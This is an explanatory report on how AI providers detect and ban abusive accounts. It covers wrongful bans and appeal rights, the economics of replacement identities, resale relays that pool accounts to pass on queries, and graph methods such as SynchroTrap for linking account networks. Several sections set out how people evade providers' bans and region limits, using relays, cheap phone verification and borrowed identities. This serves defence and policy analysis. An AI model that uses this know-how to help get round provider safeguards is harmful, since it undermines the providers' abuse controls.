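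The best-documented reversal concerns a security researcher known as log4j, whose account OpenAI closed for "Cyber Abuse" on 23 October 2026, about two days after the researcher published posts about gaining full control of a Samsung television. The notice gave that category but no specific activity, according to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026). The researcher claimed to have lost about $500 in credit and to have used OpenAI's models only for reverse engineering (working out how compiled software works), not to find or exploit security holes.

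Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote publicly that such blocks were largely accidental because it is hard to decide where the boundaries lie, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. He said that OpenAI's programming tool Codex did not prohibit reverse engineering. On 3 November, 11 days after the ban, log4j posted a screenshot of an e-mail in which OpenAI apologised and restored the account. The e-mail didn't mention reverse engineering or any change of policy, according to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). OpenAI has not confirmed what triggered the ban, so the link to the television rests on the researcher's account.

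Security research is hard for any detector to judge, because an honest researcher and an intruder may ask the same questions about the same program. Since February 2026 OpenAI has offered Trusted Access for Cyber, under which verified defenders are refused less often when they analyse malware or reverse-engineer programs. The scheme is in effect an allowlist that corrects for the detector's mistakes. It helps only those who have applied and passed the check, and CafeF could not establish whether log4j had done so.

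A new series of complaints began on 7 November. A subscriber to ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month, wrote on OpenAI's forum that the service had rejected a login without warning, with the error "account_deactivated". The user had connected through VPN servers in several countries and suspected this was the cause. According to IT之家's *曝 ChatGPT 突现封号风波，200 美元 Pro 用户也遭殃*, OpenAI's support staff gave no reason for the ban, said they couldn't handle individual appeals in a public forum, and pointed to the appeal form.

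Another Pro subscriber reported on Reddit that OpenAI had linked their account to one it had closed earlier. The subscriber denied having any other account and said that OpenAI had refused the appeal after about an hour. *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, reports that a customer of about four years claimed on 8 November that OpenAI had rejected two appeals, one within minutes and the other in about a minute. OpenAI has not confirmed these times, but if they are accurate, a person can hardly have examined the case in any depth.

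机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) called the events a mass ban in its headline, but presented its explanations as guesses. Users suspected that OpenAI was targeting people who resell access or copy models, or following up on new limits, introduced around 2 November, on how many paid accounts could share a device or card. Others thought that OpenAI was removing accounts ahead of new usage policies due on 20 November. The complaints often involved shared or resold accounts, but some involved accounts whose owners said they had done neither.

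By 8 November, OpenAI had not given a common explanation or a count. Minfin's *Власники платних підписок ChatGPT втрачають доступ до акаунтів* (2026) noted a day later that there was no confirmation of a mass campaign or of a connection between the cases. It also pointed out that refusing an IP address is different from closing an account. OpenAI's help pages warn that security checks at the network edge may refuse a VPN address, and they suggest switching the VPN off. Such a refusal would keep a customer out until they changed connection, but it would not close the account.

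OpenAI confirmed wrongful suspensions in June, but the evidence for a wave in November came from users' reports. The evidence for the log4j case is stronger than for November but weaker than for June. The apology is known only from the researcher's screenshot, but an OpenAI employee had publicly acknowledged the general problem.

Many users believe that publicity gets accounts back, but hardly any of the 42,000 people whose bans Anthropic reversed can have been in the news. rvarella complained of not having thousands of followers to "make noise". Dunnagan did recover his Google account after senior staff noticed his post, though outsiders mostly hear about recoveries that were publicized.

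For many banned users, losing their data mattered more than losing the service. Anthropic lets holders of ordinary Claude accounts log in after a usage-policy ban to export their data. OpenAI's support staff directed rvarella to a separate privacy portal for the same purpose. An export reduces the harm from a wrong ban, which matters if appeals are slow, but it doesn't correct the ban.

### Who is entitled to a reason and an appeal?

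Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores information for its users must give a reason when it closes an account because that information is illegal or breaks the company's terms. Article 20 applies only to online platforms, which also make users' information available to the public. Platforms must give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, and must not decide complaints by automated means alone. Small firms are mostly exempt from Article 20.

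Unlike a social network, a chatbot that answers one person in private does not publish what its users write, although it may have features that do, such as a public catalogue of customised chatbots. Anthropic therefore considers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai to fall within the EU Digital Services Act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and its search function, the catalogue of GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT), the developer forum and the video generator Sora, but not the API. A developer in the EU whose API account OpenAI closes may therefore have weaker rights under the Act than one whose post it removes from the forum.

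Even for ChatGPT, OpenAI promises only that users can challenge "certain" decisions under Article 20 of the Act. Article 17 concerns bans based on information the user provided, so it may not cover a ban for being in the wrong country or having the wrong owner. If a complaint from an EU user falls under Article 20, a refusal after one minute would raise the question of whether a person was involved. The November reports don't show where those users lived.

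Users can also take some disputes to an independent body under Article 21, although its decisions are not binding. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, hears complaints about suspended accounts. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it covers only Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, none of which is a provider's chatbot or model API.

The Act also requires companies to publish statistics, which can be easy to misread. OpenAI counts warnings to users as service suspensions, and it reports two actions if it both removes an item and closes the account. Someone who added up the suspensions would therefore overestimate how many people had lost access. Anthropic says the standard forms don't always suit a service like Claude.ai.

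Outside these rules, users mainly depend on a company's promises. OpenAI says it "may" notify users of its reasons and will reverse a ban if an appeal succeeds. It also warns that misuse of the complaints process can lead to penalties. The warning may discourage false reports, but it could also deter an innocent customer from making a third appeal.

### Passing entries to other companies

An abuser banned by one provider can move to another, so providers have reason to share what they find. They may pass on an address, a fingerprint of a payment card, or a description of the prompts that a group of accounts had in common. Addresses are the simplest to use but go out of date fastest. A card fingerprint stays useful longer, but sharing it reveals something about a particular customer. A prompt pattern need not identify anyone, but it may also match honest customers who copied the same template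 from a website.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets its members share information about threats. Governments can also distribute warnings. In September 2026, the American agencies CISA (which handles cybersecurity), the NSA and the FBI issued a joint advisory about Chinese companies that were copying American models on a large scale. Providers can learn what to look for from this kind of advisory, even if it doesn't include a ready-made blocklist.

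Security companies can supply a blocklist. In the same month, Team Cymru gave AI providers the addresses of relays, intermediaries that pool accounts and pass on their customers' queries. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans*, reports that the company had confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later counted more than 80,000. The 10,867 relays were spread over 457 hosting networks, and no network had more than about 11% of them. A provider that blocked only the largest network would have missed almost nine-tenths of these relays, so a list of individual addresses was much more useful.

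Team Cymru could see how much data passed through some relays but not the prompts or answers, so it couldn't determine whether anyone was using them to copy a model. The relays' addresses also belonged to rented servers, which may have new tenants within weeks. Before banning the accounts behind a listed address, a provider could check its own logs to see whether that address sent queries from many unrelated accounts. This would give the provider a second signal with largely different sources of error, and would help it notice when the relay had moved.

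Without such checks, one company's mistakes spread to other companies. The invented detector from earlier produced 900 correct bans and 4,995 wrong ones. If its operator shares all 5,895 entries as card fingerprints, and a tenth of these customers also use a second provider that bans matches automatically, the second provider will close about 90 abusive accounts and 500 innocent ones. An innocent customer who wins an appeal at the first company stays banned at the second unless the first also sends out the correction.

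A third provider may then find the same customer on both lists and treat the listings as independent evidence. It would multiply the odds by 180 twice and conclude that the customer was 97% likely to be abusive. The probability is still 15%, because the second company only copied the first. To prevent this, whoever shares an entry has to say where it came from, what kind of evidence supports it and when it should expire, and anyone who passes it on has to include that information.

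## How do banned users return, and what does it cost them?

A ban applies to an identifier, not to the person using it. When an operator closes an account, its user keeps their skills, their plans and usually their money, and needs only another account. If one costs two dollars, they can return for two dollars and some inconvenience. How well a source blocklist protects a service therefore depends largely on the identity cost, which is the money and time needed to get another working account.

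### Why one person can pose as many

The classic argument comes from research on peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers store files or run calculations for each other. Such a system might keep copies of a file on ten computers so that no single dishonest owner can destroy it. The copies give no protection if all ten are really one computer using ten names. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur examined whether the other participants could detect this.

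Without a trusted authority, a service can only check that users are distinct by setting a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving several hard puzzles at once. Douceur proved that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass for ρ participants. If the puzzle has to be easy enough for an old phone, a server 1,000 times as fast can pose as 1,000 phones. Douceur also proved that everyone has to solve their puzzles at the same time, or the attacker can solve them one after another and collect any number of identities.

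The second weakness matters more for a machine learning service, because people register at all hours. Someone who solves a CAPTCHA to open one account can solve another a minute later. Asking existing customers to vouch for new ones doesn't help much either. If a new account needs three existing ones to vouch for it, someone who already has three accounts can create as many more as they like.

Douceur concluded that a large system needs a central authority to establish identities. A commercial service is the authority for its own accounts, but a registration form doesn't show whether two accounts belong to the same person, so the service has to rely on phone companies, card issuers and the organisations that allocate IP addresses. Douceur warned that changes in such outside systems can undermine the security that depends on them, citing a proposed privacy feature for IPv6 addresses. Virtual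 phone numbers, which businesses can buy by the thousand, have since weakened phone checks in a similar way.

A later review, *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, agrees that only trusted certification could eliminate the problem, but notes that Douceur gave no way to ensure each person gets just one certificate. In practice this takes a manual or in-person check, which is expensive for a large service. The certifying authority must also find and revoke stolen identities.

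### How cheap names hurt honest newcomers

An operator that can't stop people from returning under new names can make new names less useful. Friedman and Resnick analyzed how this harms everyone else in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999; journal version 2001).

In their model, a large group of players meet in random pairs over many rounds. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each, and two who cheat get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other loses 1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers joins.

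If nobody can change names, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round, and cheating doesn't pay. If new names are free, a player can cheat, take the 2 points and return as a newcomer whom everyone trusts. The others can prevent this by treating newcomers badly in their first round, so that a new name costs at least as much as cheating gains. But this lowers the average payoff per round from 1 to

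1 − α / (2 − α)

The loss is about 5% if a tenth of the players are new in each round, and about 11% if a fifth are. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers suffer because nobody can distinguish them from cheats who have changed names.

Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies. A girl who said she was 15 deceived the group for months. Afterwards, many members stopped posting, and the group agreed to give a coordinator information to verify that they were parents of premature babies. The suspicion put off some newcomers.

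A machine learning service can likewise give new accounts low query limits or fewer features. This slows down a returning abuser, but also a developer who has a product to launch that week. In the model, veterans gain something when they cheat a newcomer, whereas the only gain from a customer's low query limit is that the operator may have less abuse to deal with.

An entry fee would let the operator trust newcomers from the start, but the same fee hurts some people more than others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a fee of *F* costs a poor player the equivalent of *F* points and a rich one only *F*/100. If players stay for ten rounds on average, an honest player collects about 10 points, while cheating once brings 1 extra point. The fee has to reach about 100 to deter the rich player, but the poor player won't pay more than 10. A fee high enough to keep out rich abusers can therefore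 also keep out poor honest customers.

### The price of one more query

Suppose an account costs *c* and lets an abuser make *n* useful queries before the operator bans it. If the abuser then buys another account and continues, buying accounts adds *c*/*n* to the price of each query. The figures in this table are invented.

| Price of an account | Useful queries before the ban | Identity cost per query |
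|---|---|---|
| $2 | 500 | $0.004 |
| $2 | 4 | $0.50 |
| $50 | 500 | $0.10 |

An abuser who earns five cents per query after paying the service's normal charges would continue in the first case and give up in the other two. The operator can therefore deter this abuser either by catching accounts sooner or by making them more expensive.

A one-time $50 charge adds half a cent per query for an honest customer who sends 10,000 queries, a twentieth of what the abuser pays per query, but some people can't afford the $50. Catching an abuser after four queries adds no charge for honest customers, but a detector that acts on so little evidence will probably ban more of them by mistake.

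The model also gives the cost of evading the defence that Chen and colleagues designed, which allows an attacker about 51 queries per account. At $2 per account, new accounts add about four cents to the cost of each query. The Boundary Attack used up 288 accounts on average, so one altered picture would cost $576 in accounts. That would stop someone merely curious, but perhaps not someone who expected to steal $10,000 with the picture. Cheap accounts would not help against Blacklight, which compares queries across all accounts.

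If a single answer is enough to cause harm, *n* need only be 1. Someone who wants one piece of dangerous information can spend the full price of an account on it, and banning the account afterwards is too late to keep the information from them.

Sellers can even make money by opening an account. Qian (2026), an Oxford China Policy Lab researcher who studied the trade in access to American models for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that some sellers register accounts in bulk to collect the $5 credit that Anthropic gives new API customers. If registration costs 50 cents, each account nets them $4.50, and they lose nothing if they are banned after spending the credit. Ending the free credit could reduce this abuse more than detecting accounts faster, but honest newcomers would lose their free trial.

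### Delay, lost work and exposure

The formula *c*/*n* assumes that a replacement account is available at once and works as well as the old one. In practice, a banned user may lose saved conversations, prepaid credit and an unfinished job. Services also often charge less for text they have recently processed for the same account, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. Qian notes that a user who frequently changes accounts loses this discount and pays full price for the same text again.

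Returning can also reveal who is behind the accounts. LapDogs, an example from outside machine learning, is a network of hacked routers and rented servers that Chinese state hackers use to hide where their attacks come from. According to Help Net Security's *Twice-exposed Chinese proxy network resurfaces and leaves familiar clues behind* (2026), security companies exposed it in 2025 and again in July 2026. Four of its control servers then shut down, but within a month the network was running on new ones.

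Adam Dorian Wong and Cody Welu of Dakota State University found the new servers because the operators had reused a file name from an old one. That led them to six machines in total, which they watched for about a month while the operators brought them towards full capacity. The weeks of disruption and a third exposure probably hurt the operators much more than the price of the new servers. Wong and Welu still concluded that blocking IP addresses is not enough, because attackers treat the addresses as disposable.

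### What accounts cost on the market

Most online services send a code to a new user's phone number. Sellers with many SIM cards or virtual numbers will receive that code for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) tracked the daily price of this service for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average prices for the year to July 2025. The last column shows the added cost per query if an account lasted for 500 queries.

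| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification | Added per query |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 0.99 cents |
| Australia | $3.24 | 0.65 cents |
| United States | $0.26 | 0.05 cents |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 0.02 cents |
| Russia | $0.08 | 0.02 cents |

These prices are for social networks, shops and similar sites, so verifying a chatbot account may cost more or less. They also cover only the phone check. Still, even the Japanese price adds less than a cent per query if the user can send 500 queries before the operator notices the abuse.

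The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. But those prices don't protect a service that accepts numbers from many countries, because an abuser can choose the cheapest country on its list. Location matters more on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see the number and its country code. Verification cost an average of $1.02 on WhatsApp and $0.89 on Telegram, compared with $0.10 on Instagram. In the month before a national election, prices for that country rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily address voters in another.

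The advertised price may also understate what a working account costs. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% with another. If buyers pay for failed attempts, a verification advertised at eight cents costs about 38 cents from the first seller and nine from the second. The researchers attribute much of the difference to virtual numbers, which many platforms have learned to recognise and refuse. A number from an ordinary SIM card is much harder to distinguish from a normal customer's. Refusing virtual numbers therefore raises the cost of a new identity without affecting most honest users, though it shuts out people who have no other kind of number.

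Crackdowns on sellers of phone verification have had mixed results. Russia banned registration on behalf of third parties, and by September 2025 the sellers had suspended verification with Russian numbers. But sellers based in Russia still offered numbers from other countries, and the ban would have done little for services that already rejected Russian numbers. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, which are banks of SIM cards. The average British price of ten cents comes from a period that ended in July 2025, so it can't show the law's effect once in force.

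Accounts that have passed stricter checks usually cost more. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers*, a security company's 2026 survey of shops that sell accounts, found one selling trusted advertising accounts for £5 to €300. Another sold accounts with a verified identity as a separate category. Sellers need only a few people who will lend their real identity for money, though most people may be very reluctant to do so, as Friedman and Resnick expected. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass checks in person, and that iris scans collected for an earlier identity scheme sold for under $30. If an account with a borrowed identity cost $100 and lasted for 500 queries, it would add 20 cents to the cost of each query.

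### Who sells access and who pools it

Many excluded users pay a relay to pass on their queries instead of opening their own accounts. Relaying can be legitimate, as Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) points out, and some well-known companies do it under contract with the providers. The relays discussed here use accounts that the provider would close if it knew how the holders obtained or used them.

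Qian divides this trade into three levels. Suppliers at the top sell accounts, phone verification and means of payment. Relay operators in the middle combine the accounts, spread the work among them and replace them when necessary. Customers at the bottom include individual developers, companies that use the relay for internal work and smaller resellers who buy in bulk. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain. When a provider bans an account, the relay loses some money, but the account seller may get another order. Qian says suppliers can set up a replacement within hours.

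Relays often charge much less than the provider. Qian found that they usually sold a dollar's worth of tokens (the pieces of text by which providers bill) for one yuan, and put typical prices at 70% to 90% below the official ones. These prices don't fit a simple reading of *c*/*n*. A relay that bought accounts and also paid the normal charge for every query would have to charge more than the provider to break even, so relays that charge less must be getting the queries themselves for less than the normal charge.

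Relays can offer low prices in several ways. Besides free credits, Qian lists unused allowances, discounts meant for students or companies, and flat-rate subscriptions shared among several customers. Some relays also use accounts paid for with stolen cards, but nobody knows how many. Others save money by supplying a different model from the one advertised. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany audited 17 relays and found that many answers came from such substitutes. On a medical test, the relays' "Gemini-2.5" scored 37%, compared with almost 84% through the official API. A low price may therefore mean that the customer isn't getting the restricted model at all.

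Some of the accounts belong to real companies. *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026) describes brokers who buy credits that start-ups have received and don't need. One start-up founder received an offer of access at 40% to 50% below the list price, and one broker claimed to have an account that could spend $100,000 a day. An identity check might not stop this, because the account holder may be the company it claims to be. With an account that large, the identity cost per query is close to zero unless the operator notices a change in the company's usage.

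When a query arrives through a relay, the provider can read it but sees the relay's account and address instead of the customer's. The relay may combine twenty people's queries in one account and spread one person's queries over twenty accounts, which weakens any detector that relies on each account's history, including a query store kept per account. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies* adds that relays use several cloud platforms as well as many accounts, and that this mixture makes malicious activity hard to detect. If the provider bans an account over one customer's queries, the relay can send that customer's next query through another account, and the banned account's other customers may notice a short interruption at most.

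Qian objects to relying on bans mainly because people who want help with a biological weapon could use the same route as developers who only want a better programming tool. Account bans as a safety measure depend on the provider being able to link behaviour to a person, and a relay breaks that link. The provider can still refuse dangerous queries based on their content, whichever account they come from.

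### How large is the relay trade?

The best count of relays comes from Team Cymru, the security company that gave providers a list of relay addresses in September 2026. Markovic reports that the count rose from 10,867 in the first eight days to more than 80,000. Part of that rise may reflect a longer search, so the trade may have grown less than the count did.

Almost all of the first 10,867 ran one of two related programs that anyone can download. The newer one can manage customers and bill them individually, so a newcomer doesn't need to write any software. Its project page lists 26 commercial sponsors, of which 15 sell access through relays, seven sell connections through home internet addresses and two sell accounts. The sponsors match the levels that Qian describes, and their sponsorship shows that suppliers think relay operators are worth advertising to.

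Team Cymru also examined 304 relays running on servers rented from a few companies in the United States. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, or about 13 per relay. Over eight days in late August, these addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. An address may be shared by a whole office or belong to another reseller, so the number of people could be much higher.

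Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Team Cymru considered the volume consistent with large-scale automated querying, but couldn't confirm copying or any other abuse without seeing the prompts. Ordinary programming work could also produce this ratio, because coding software may resend a long conversation and several files to get back a few changed lines.

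The number of relays is also a poor guide to the number of businesses. Qian notes that some Chinese developers run their own relay so that strangers cannot read their work. A scan would probably count such a relay the same as one with a thousand paying customers.

Press accounts describe the sellers in more detail but give less evidence of how many there are. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, by Ibrahim Dagher, Kevin Xiao and Tal Feldman, published by the legal site Lawfare in November 2026, describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants sell access to Claude, ChatGPT and other American models. Resellers like these advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward queries through accounts registered abroad. The detail about the building comes from The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*,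 which attributes it to one occupant and puts the total at roughly 30 tenants. Both articles therefore rely on one person's account of one building, in a district full of universities and technology companies. That account fits the other evidence of an open trade but can't show how common such offices are.

In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned that the trade in relayed access could lead to data leaks, privacy breaches and unauthorised transfers of data abroad, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). A relay operator can store every question and answer, and Qian reports claims by Chinese developers that some operators earn more from selling these records than from selling access. Nobody has verified how widespread such sales are. Qian thinks the government is not especially motivated to stop developers from using American models.

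### What the customers want

Some relay customers copy models, and Anthropic and the White House have both described copying campaigns that used thousands of such accounts. But many others want ordinary access. Qian, relying partly on informal conversations, lists students, professors, employees of technology companies, independent developers and hobbyists. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) says buyers want cheap tokens and a way around regional restrictions and, "in some cases", data for distillation.

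*Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that low prices are enough to explain why companies and individuals use relays. Its author admits to being frustrated at having no legitimate access to Anthropic's services. The post lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at $7.50 per million output tokens from the most reputable relays, and GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, at $4.20. Some buyers evidently consider the American model worth the difference.

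No source gives the share of each kind of customer, and those shares would not show how much copying goes on. If 1,000 students sent 100 queries each and one laboratory sent a million, the laboratory would be one customer in 1,001 but would account for 91% of the queries. A provider could estimate the shares better than an outsider by sampling the queries it receives from known relays, although a relay may also sell ordinary users' records to someone who trains a model on them.

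Higher identity costs will probably affect these customers differently. If relay prices rose sharply, a student could switch to a Chinese model, while a laboratory that badly wanted the answers might keep paying. Friedman and Resnick found the same problem with entry fees, which drive out the poorest customers before the richest abusers. Higher prices might still help the provider, because a relay with fewer ordinary customers has less ordinary traffic in which to hide the copying. Hackaday expects extra obstacles to push resellers towards easier targets, which may include a small company's support chatbot. Willison had become more cautious about putting his own applications online because the owner of an abused application pays the bill.

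## How can a service ban a network of accounts at once?

A provider that closes one account in a relay's pool leaves the others working. It can ban them together if it can tell which accounts belong to the same relay. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account used to help draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. The account was newly opened with a randomly generated e-mail address. Its operator had logged in through the same proxies as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned, and the operator turned out to be a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

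Providers can look for connections between accounts and ban whole groups at once. They can also make each new identity more expensive, so that large pools of accounts are no longer profitable.

### From shared details to a network

An operator can find a network of accounts by treating each account as a node in a graph and linking any two that have something in common. They might share a payment card, a device or an IP address, be active at the same hours, or send nearly identical prompts, which software can find by matching the prompts' fingerprints. Each shared detail strengthens the link. The operator reviews groups with many strong links and can ban their members together.

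A shared detail should count for more if unrelated people seldom have it in common. One way to set its weight is

weight = log₁₀ (share of same-party pairs with the detail in common / share of other pairs with it in common)

If 20% of pairs of accounts run by one party share an address, and 2% of other pairs do, a shared address has a ratio of 10 and a weight of 1. Each point of weight multiplies by ten the odds that one party runs both accounts. Suppose a shared card or device has a weight of 3, near-identical prompts have a weight of 2, and a shared address and the same active hours have a weight of 1 each. These weights and the six accounts below are invented.

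| Account | Card | Device | Address | Active hours | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | X | 2–5 a.m. | Common template |
| B | 1 | 2 | Y | 2–5 a.m. | Common template |
| C | 2 | 2 | Y | 2–5 a.m. | Common template |
| D | 2 | 3 | X | 2–5 a.m. | Common template |
| E | 3 | 4 | X | 9 a.m.–5 p.m. | Varied |
| F | 4 | 5 | Z | 2–5 a.m. | Common template |

Suppose the odds that one party runs two randomly chosen accounts are 1 to 100,000. A shared card alone raises them to 1 to 100, or about 1%, which is far too low for a ban. A and B share a card, their hours and their prompts, for a total score of 6. That multiplies the original odds by a million, to 10 to 1, or 91%. C and D also score 6. B and C share everything except a card and score 7, which gives 99%.

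If the operator requires a score of at least 6, the links A–B, B–C and C–D join four accounts into one group. No single shared detail would have been enough to reach that score. A and D score only 4, which alone would mean a 9% chance that they belong together, but B and C connect them. E shares only an address with A and D, and may work in the same building. F scores 3 with each of the four and may have copied the template from a website.

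As with two detectors, this works only if the details are independent. A small firm might pay for three subscriptions with one card, and its staff might share an address, work the same hours and start from the same company template. Each pair of accounts would then score 7, the same as B and C, but all four details have one innocent cause, which the calculation counts four times. The firm's accounts are connected, but the operator still needs evidence that they broke a rule, because a link is evidence only of a connection.

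When a group ban is justified, it can make abuse much more expensive. Suppose an abuser buys 100 accounts at $2 each and uses them one after another, getting 500 queries from each. The accounts then add 0.4 cents to the cost of each query. If the service bans 79 unused accounts along with the first one, only 21 accounts produce answers, and the added cost rises to about 1.9 cents per query.

### How Facebook found accounts that acted together

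*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook used to find such groups. In one example, 450 accounts uploaded photographs to advertise diet pills. Over a week, these accounts switched together among a small set of IP addresses. Uploads from 450 ordinary accounts were much more spread out in time and came from many more addresses.

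SynchroTrap records each action as a user *U*, a time *T* and a constraint *C*, which is something the attacker can't easily vary. For photo uploads, *C* is the IP address. For fake "likes", it is the page that somebody has paid to promote. Actions by two users match if

*C*ᵢ = *C*ⱼ and |*T*ᵢ − *T*ⱼ| ≤ *T*ₛᵢₘ

where *T*ₛᵢₘ might be an hour. The software then calculates how similar the two users are over a period such as a week:

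similarity = matched actions / (actions of user *i* + actions of user *j* − matched actions)

If two accounts each upload ten photographs and eight of them match, their similarity is 8 / 12, or 0.67, because each matching pair counts once in the total. Two colleagues who share an office address but upload at different times might have only two matches, which gives 2 / 18, or 0.11. The software links pairs above a similarity threshold, joins linked pairs into groups and flags groups above a certain size. Facebook kept its thresholds secret.

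SynchroTrap compares only users who share an address or a target, because comparing all 600 million daily users with each other would have meant about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ pairs. More than 100,000 people a day logged in from some addresses, which can still leave many comparisons, so the software also divides the data into short overlapping periods. On 200 machines, processing a day's data took a few hours and the weekly grouping took about 15 hours.

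The table shows what the system found in August 2013. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples of the flagged accounts to estimate how many were malicious.

| Activity | Groups | Accounts | Confirmed in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following people on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photographs | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
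| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

These are very good results, though they don't show how many malicious accounts the system missed. An error rate of 1% would also mean about 7,300 accounts wrongly flagged for page likes alone. Facebook's response allowed for such mistakes. It gave large groups of accounts a CAPTCHA, cancelled their fake likes and other actions, and sent their photographs for further checks.

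SynchroTrap relies on attackers being short of resources or time. They have few machines, or a customer who wants a certain number of followers by Friday. An attacker with more patience could spread the work out, at the price of higher costs and slower delivery. Cao and colleagues argue that the system still limits the damage, however many accounts the attacker has. If the week contains *w* matching periods, they show that the number of accounts that can use one address or target without detection is less than

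C(*w*, ⌊*w*/2⌋)

which is the number of ways to choose half of the periods. For four periods this is 6. But for a week of one-hour periods, *w* is 168 and the limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, which restricts nobody. The real protection comes from the attackers' costs and deadlines.

The system can also miss short bursts of activity, which Facebook left to other software.

### Linking accounts that use a language model

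Fake likes all have to go to the same page, so a service can identify the group by its target. But someone copying a language model can spread the work over thousands of different prompts, and a relay's customers send their queries whenever they like. Honest customers may also look synchronised. For example, two unrelated firms that process documents at midnight on the same cloud platform could share an address range and a timetable. A provider that copied Facebook's design would therefore probably miss some relays and flag some ordinary businesses.

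Anthropic uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts that belong to relays. Instead of banning these accounts one by one, it tries to trace them to an organisation so that it can act against everything the organisation holds. In one case, a Chinese studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps. Anthropic closed many throwaway organisations and the accounts of the studio's own employees. The studio had also varied the internal names in its apps to avoid the similarity checks that app stores use to connect related apps.

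Group bans fail when the provider finds only part of a network. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, but the traffic quickly moved to a second pool that Anthropic had not yet closed. A provider that discovers one pool may therefore want to watch it for a while before banning it, although waiting gives the copier more answers.

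Some of these accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A link between two accounts may therefore show only that they have the same seller. A shared seller is reason enough to close both accounts if the seller breaks the rules, but it doesn't show who wrote a particular query.

### Making each identity more expensive

A phone or card check costs an abuser money and gives the operator another detail for linking accounts. The cost per account depends on how many accounts one number or card can open. If a card costs $5 and can pay for 50 accounts, it adds ten cents to the cost of each. A limit of two accounts per card raises that to $2.50.

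In early November 2026 OpenAI reportedly began limiting how many paid ChatGPT accounts can be connected to one device or card. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT ждет радикальное обновление*, which cites OpenAI, reports that the limits cover the Go, Plus and Pro plans. If too many accounts are connected, the system blocks new purchases or requires the user to sign out. Signing out or cancelling a subscription does not necessarily lift the restriction. Business, Enterprise, Edu and free accounts do not count towards the device limit, according to 新智元's *ChatGPT要和Codex抢额度了！奥特曼一声令下，12月Token全部合池* (2026).

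OpenAI has not published the numbers, according to *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026), an article by the German IT consultancy ctsd. ctsd describes the aim as stopping people from combining several cheap subscriptions instead of paying for a more expensive plan. If so, the limits may have as much to do with pricing as with abuse. They would also do little against a relay that uses free or business accounts. An undated thread on OpenAI's forum, *How many users can subscribe to ChatGPT using the same payment method?*, mentions an earlier restriction on "too many users" with one payment method, but the poster couldn't find out that number either.

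Identity papers are harder to obtain in bulk than cards. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking developers to verify their organisation before using some of its advanced models through the API. Under the rules at the time, this took a government-issued identity document from a supported country. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so verifying 100 organisations in the same month would have taken 100 documents. Requiring approval for intermediaries that pass on access to models would amount to an allowlist of relays. OpenAI planned to introduce such a requirement under the usage policies due on 20 November 2026, according to 机器之心.

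Anthropic can demand an identity check when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. OpenAI may also close an account if its owner doesn't confirm their identity, according to Minfin. Checking only suspicious customers spares most people the trouble, and it can harm far fewer innocent customers than banning every suspicious account immediately. The hypothetical detector described earlier flagged 900 abusive accounts and 4,995 innocent ones. If the operator asked all of them for identification and 5% of the innocent customers couldn't or wouldn't provide it, about 250 innocent customers would lose their accounts instead of 4,995. If a fifth of the abusers passed with someone else's papers, 180 abusive accounts would remain.

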